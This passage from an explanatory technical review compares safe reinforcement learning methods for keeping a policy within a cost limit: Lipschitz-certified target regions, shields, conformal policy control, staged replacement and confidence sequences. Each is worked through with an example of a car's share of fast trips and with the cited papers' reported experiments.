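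The same idea works for the car if the dial is the share of fast trips, p. Changing p by 0.01 changes the cost by at most 0.01, so L can be set to 1. If the cost at p = 0.02 is at most 0.03, every p up to 0.09 is known to be safe without a trial. If trials at p = 0.09 then show a cost of at most 0.05, the safe region extends to p = 0.14.

Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of every trial staying within the limit is at least 1 − Δ. To cover all trials at once, PLS widens its bounds as trials accumulate. With 100 candidate pairs and Δ = 0.05, the upper bound is 4.0 standard deviations above the prediction at the first trial and 5.9 at the hundredth. The proof assumes that the Gaussian process describes the cost correctly. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models are not always feasible, so a few unsafe deployments may occur.

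In tests on nine simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 20, PLS was the only one of seven methods whose average cost over five runs was within the limit on every task. CDT with the usual targets exceeded the limit on two tasks, where its costs were 2.23 and 1.12 times the limit. PLS reduced these to 0.77 and 0.90, while the reward fell from 0.47 to 0.41 on the first task and from 0.60 to 0.59 on the second.

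The certified region covers target returns, not preference weights, and using weights in place of targets would be dangerous. Suppose the input is a weight w, the car drives slowly at w = 0.45, and the upper bound on its cost there is 0.03. With L = 1, PLS would add every weight up to 0.52 to the region, although above 0.5 the car always drives fast and has a cost of 0.30. No finite L is valid across such a jump. An operator could instead train a network with a separate target for each objective and use w to choose among the certified targets. The region would then remain valid when the weights change, but exploring it would take more trials. PLS needs few trials partly because it has only two inputs to tune.

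### Filtering single actions

A shield removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses among the rest. Galesloot and colleagues compute one from the log, lists of unsafe and target states, and knowledge of which transitions are possible. They put Hoeffding's margin around each estimated transition probability, splitting δ among the possible transitions. For each action, they then calculate the probability of reaching a target state before an unsafe one, assuming the worst transition probabilities within the margins and the safest possible actions afterwards. The shield permits the action if this probability is above 1 − θ, where θ is the risk the operator accepts.

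This calculation doesn't use rewards, so the same shield is valid for every w. Galesloot and colleagues apply the shield while computing a policy, but a car could also check the list of permitted actions while driving. An operator could then filter policies for unforeseen weights.

A shield either permits an action in a given state or forbids it, so it cannot limit fast driving to 28% of trips. With δ = 0.1, the worst-case incident rate for fast driving in the example is about 0.40. If θ = 0.10, the shield forbids fast driving altogether, including on the 2% of trips where the logging policy drives fast.

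Shields are more useful when the state separates safe uses of an action from dangerous ones. Suppose again that half the trips are on motorways and half in towns, with incident rates of 0.05 and 0.55 for fast driving. With about 1,000 fast motorway trips in the log, the shield could permit fast driving on motorways and forbid it in towns. Half of the user's trips would then be fast, with an expected incident rate of 0.035. Applying the same share of fast trips to all roads could not give as many fast trips at so low an incident rate.

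The guarantee is weaker than it may seem because the calculation ignores risks the agent has already taken and assumes it will take no unnecessary ones later. Suppose a trip has 20 stretches, and driving fast on a stretch causes a crash with probability 0.05, while driving slowly carries no risk. With θ = 0.10, the shield permits fast driving on every stretch, because the calculation assumes the car will drive slowly afterwards. If the user wants speed, the car drives fast on all 20, and the chance of a crash is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Under the old preferences, the car might have driven fast on one stretch at most, which would have kept the chance of a crash at or below 0.05.

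*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee. Its method also learns a range of transition probabilities from samples, and the paper proves that the shield allows every policy that is safe across that range and no other. With high confidence, the guarantee holds in the real environment, both during learning and in use.

Galesloot and colleagues ran 1,000 repetitions on each of four simulated problems. In the largest, a simplified Pac-Man with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs performed better on average than the unshielded runs at every log size. In another, a frozen lake with holes in the ice, policies learned from small logs avoided the holes but did not reach the goal.

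The theorem applies only when every state has at least one action that meets the threshold. In a state where no action does, the software permits the actions that come closest, so the guarantee no longer holds. The shield can also forbid actions that are rewarding and carry only a small risk, especially when the log has few records of them.

### Capping the distance from a safe policy

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, let the new policy depart from a safe one by an amount that they calibrate on the safe policy's own data. The operator needs a policy π₀ with an expected cost within the limit, a record of its decisions and their costs, and a new policy π, trained in any way. The method combines the two policies into

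π_β(a|s) ∝ min{π(a|s), β · π₀(a|s)}.

The sign ∝ means that the method then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Before rescaling, each action is at most β times as likely as it is under the safe policy. A very small β reproduces the safe policy, and a very large one reproduces the new policy.

In the car example, π₀ drives fast on 2% of trips and π on 90%. With β = 1, slow driving gets min{0.1, 0.98} = 0.1 and fast driving gets min{0.9, 0.02} = 0.02. After rescaling, the car drives fast on 0.02/0.12 ≈ 17% of trips, at a cost of 0.067. With β = 2, the share is 0.04/0.14 ≈ 29% and the cost is 0.10, which equals the limit. Rescaling raises the combined policy's largest importance ratio above β, to 8.3 when β = 1.

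The cap also prevents the worst failure of importance sampling. If the safe policy never drives fast, β · π₀ is zero for fast driving for any β, so the combined policy never drives fast either.

The method calibrates β by trying values from small to large. For each one, it reweights the safe policy's records with importance ratios to estimate the combined policy's cost. It adds one imaginary record with the largest ratio the combined policy could produce and the worst possible cost. It then chooses the largest β for which the weighted average stays within the limit at that value and all smaller ones.

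For the car, the imaginary record is a fast trip with an incident, and its ratio is p/0.02 = 50p. The condition is

[10,000 · (0.02 + 0.28p) + 50p] / (10,000 + 50p) ≤ 0.10,

which holds up to p ≈ 0.281, or β ≈ 1.96. The imaginary record makes little difference here, but it can dominate in longer problems. If its ratio were 1,000 and the other ratios added up to 10,000, it would add 0.09 to the estimated cost and use up almost the whole limit.

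The system can choose actions by rejection sampling. It draws an action from π and accepts it with probability min{1, β · π₀(a|s)/π(a|s)}. If it rejects the action, it draws again. With β = 1.96, the car accepts every proposal to drive slowly and 4.4% of the proposals to drive fast, so it needs about seven draws per trip. Drawing from π₀ instead is more efficient when β is below 1. For a language model, rejection sampling avoids adding up the probabilities of all possible answers, but the user may have to wait while the system generates and discards several answers.

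**The guarantee.** Prinster and colleagues prove that

expected cost ≤ limit + max(limit, B − limit) · ε.

B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures the relative change in β when a different record replaces one of the calibration records. If the average change is 1%, the slack for the car is 0.009. The theorem assumes exact weights, but computing them would require summing over every possible order of the data. In practice, Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights with a mixture of past policies and estimate the largest ratio from samples.

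The expectation averages over calibration data as well as trips, so a car that is over the limit after one log can be offset by one that is under it after another. The guarantee is therefore not a certificate with error probability δ. In the example, the average over many logs is about 0.10, but nearly half the logs lead to a car that exceeds the limit. The same is true of the primal-dual loop when it uses plain estimates.

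The weaker guarantee also allows the user 28% fast trips, instead of the 19% the empirical Bernstein bound can certify. That guarantee may suit a company that calibrates hundreds of systems and cares about their average, but not an operator who calibrates once and runs the result on a whole fleet. Prinster and colleagues compare their method, conformal policy control, with the Seldonian algorithms of Thomas and colleagues, which give a guarantee with probability 1 − δ but cannot make somebody else's unsafe policy safe. Conformal policy control can do this because it changes how the policy acts.

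The guarantee also assumes that the distribution of contexts, such as the time of day or the questions users ask, stays the same. Suppose the incident rate of fast driving is 0.25 by day and 0.50 at night, and a fifth of the logged trips were at night, so the average is 0.30, as before. If 60% of the new users' trips are at night, the average rises to 0.40, and the car that drives fast on 28.1% of trips has a cost of 0.127. The calibrated β does not prevent this, because it limits only changes in the car's behaviour.

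When a user changes w, the operator can reuse all recorded costs and only has to recompute the ratios and β. If users choose their weights without seeing the calibration results, the average of their expected costs satisfies the same bound, with no correction for the number of users. But the theorem does not cover a user who tries many weights and keeps the one with the largest β, which partly selects for chance variation in the calibration data.

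The first experiment, on about 4,850 medical questions, tests the underlying calibration method, not the cap β. A language model's answers were split into single claims, and the system removed those with low confidence scores to limit the share of false claims among the rest. This share can rise as the filter gets stricter, which earlier conformal methods do not allow for. For each of 20 limits between 0.5% and 10%, the average share of false claims over 25 random splits of the data was at or below the limit. The system also kept at least as many true claims as two alternative methods.

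In the second experiment, a learner started with 48 records and chose ten more to improve its predictions. Prinster and colleagues ran this on three data sets, covering robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending, and marked some records as infeasible. With a limit of 0.2, the cap controlled the rate of infeasible choices while prediction errors fell. In some cases, the errors were lower than without the cap.

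The third experiment used a language model with 14 million parameters to design sequences of 32 symbols, as a stand-in for protein design. Without a cap, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80%. The cap kept the share near the chosen limit, and limits above 60% gave slightly better designs than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A 60% limit makes sense when failed designs waste only computing time, but it is far above the limits an operator would set for accidents. None of the three experiments changed a user's preferences.

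### Replacing the old policy in stages

*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) introduces the Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA), which automates staged deployment for one-step decisions such as ranking search results. SEA trains a new policy on the current policy's log and switches to the new policy once the lower bound on its reward reaches the upper bound on the current policy's reward. The new policy then collects data on actions that the old one rarely took, and the process repeats.

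The user loses little if the new policy is clearly better, but may wait indefinitely for it if the data are noisy. In one test with almost random clicks, an ordinary online learner scored an average of 0.014 per query below the starting policy over ten million queries, on a quality scale from 0 to 1. SEA kept the starting policy and lost nothing. On another data set with equally noisy clicks, SEA again kept the starting policy, while the online learner gained 0.085 per query. A version of SEA without confidence bounds was just as safe in all the experiments, so the experiments are weak evidence that the bounds were necessary.

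Jagerman and colleagues prove that at any given round, the probability of switching to a worse policy is at most 2δ, or 10% in their experiments. But SEA checks after every round, and the theorem does not limit the probability of making such a switch at least once across all rounds. SEA also trains and tests the new policy on the same records, but its bound requires a policy chosen independently of the test data.

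SEA compares rewards, which depend on the user's preference weights w. If a user raises the weight on speed, a fast car counts as an improvement no matter how many incidents it has. An operator with a cost limit must therefore also bound the new policy's cost.

### Bounds that stay valid at every look

Repeated checks make mistakes more likely. If an analyst computes an ordinary 95% confidence interval at ten evenly spaced times, the chance that at least one misses the true value is about 19%, and it approaches 100% as the checks continue. A confidence sequence avoids this. It is a series of bounds U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, one after each record, such that

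Pr(cost ≤ Uₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ.

The operator can check the results after every trip and end or expand a trial at any time without invalidating the guarantee. The betting bounds of Waudby-Smith and colleagues allow this because Ville's inequality holds at every step of the betting. But each bound is wider than one the analyst computes only once.

With a confidence sequence, an operator can try a new policy on a small share of trips and increase that share as the evidence improves. Let U_old and U_new be upper bounds on the costs of the old and new policies, each with half of δ. The average cost of all trips stays within the limit if the share of trips under the new policy is at most

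(limit − U_old) / (U_new − U_old).

For the car, U_old is 0.039. Before the trial, the operator knows only that a trip has at most one incident, so U_new = 1 and the new policy may run on 6.3% of trips. If U_new later falls to 0.33, the share can rise to 21%. It can never exceed 26%, because the requested policy's true incident rate is 0.272 per trip. Even counting the occasional fast trips under the old policy, at most 25% of the user's trips are fast.

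The limit holds on average across all trips, but passengers on a trial trip still face an incident rate of 0.272. An operator who finds this rate unacceptable needs a separate limit for the trial trips, and the starting share must then be zero unless other evidence supports the new policy.

An operator can also use betting to monitor a policy in full use. On every trip, the gambler bets that the incident rate is above the limit of 0.10. If the rate is within the limit, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the operator can treat a wealth of 20 as an alarm however long the monitoring lasts.

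Such an alarm cannot prevent the first incidents because it reacts to harm. If the car drives fast on 90% of trips, the alarm triggers after about 30 trips even with the best choice of stake, and about eight of those trips end in an incident. Smaller violations take longer to detect. At a true incident rate of 0.12, the alarm triggers after about 1,450 trips and 175 incidents. If the true rate is twice the limit, an alarm triggers after about 15 incidents, whether the limit is one in a hundred or one in a million. When harm appears late, as when a patient dies months after a treatment, many more people may receive the treatment before the operator has recorded 15 incidents.
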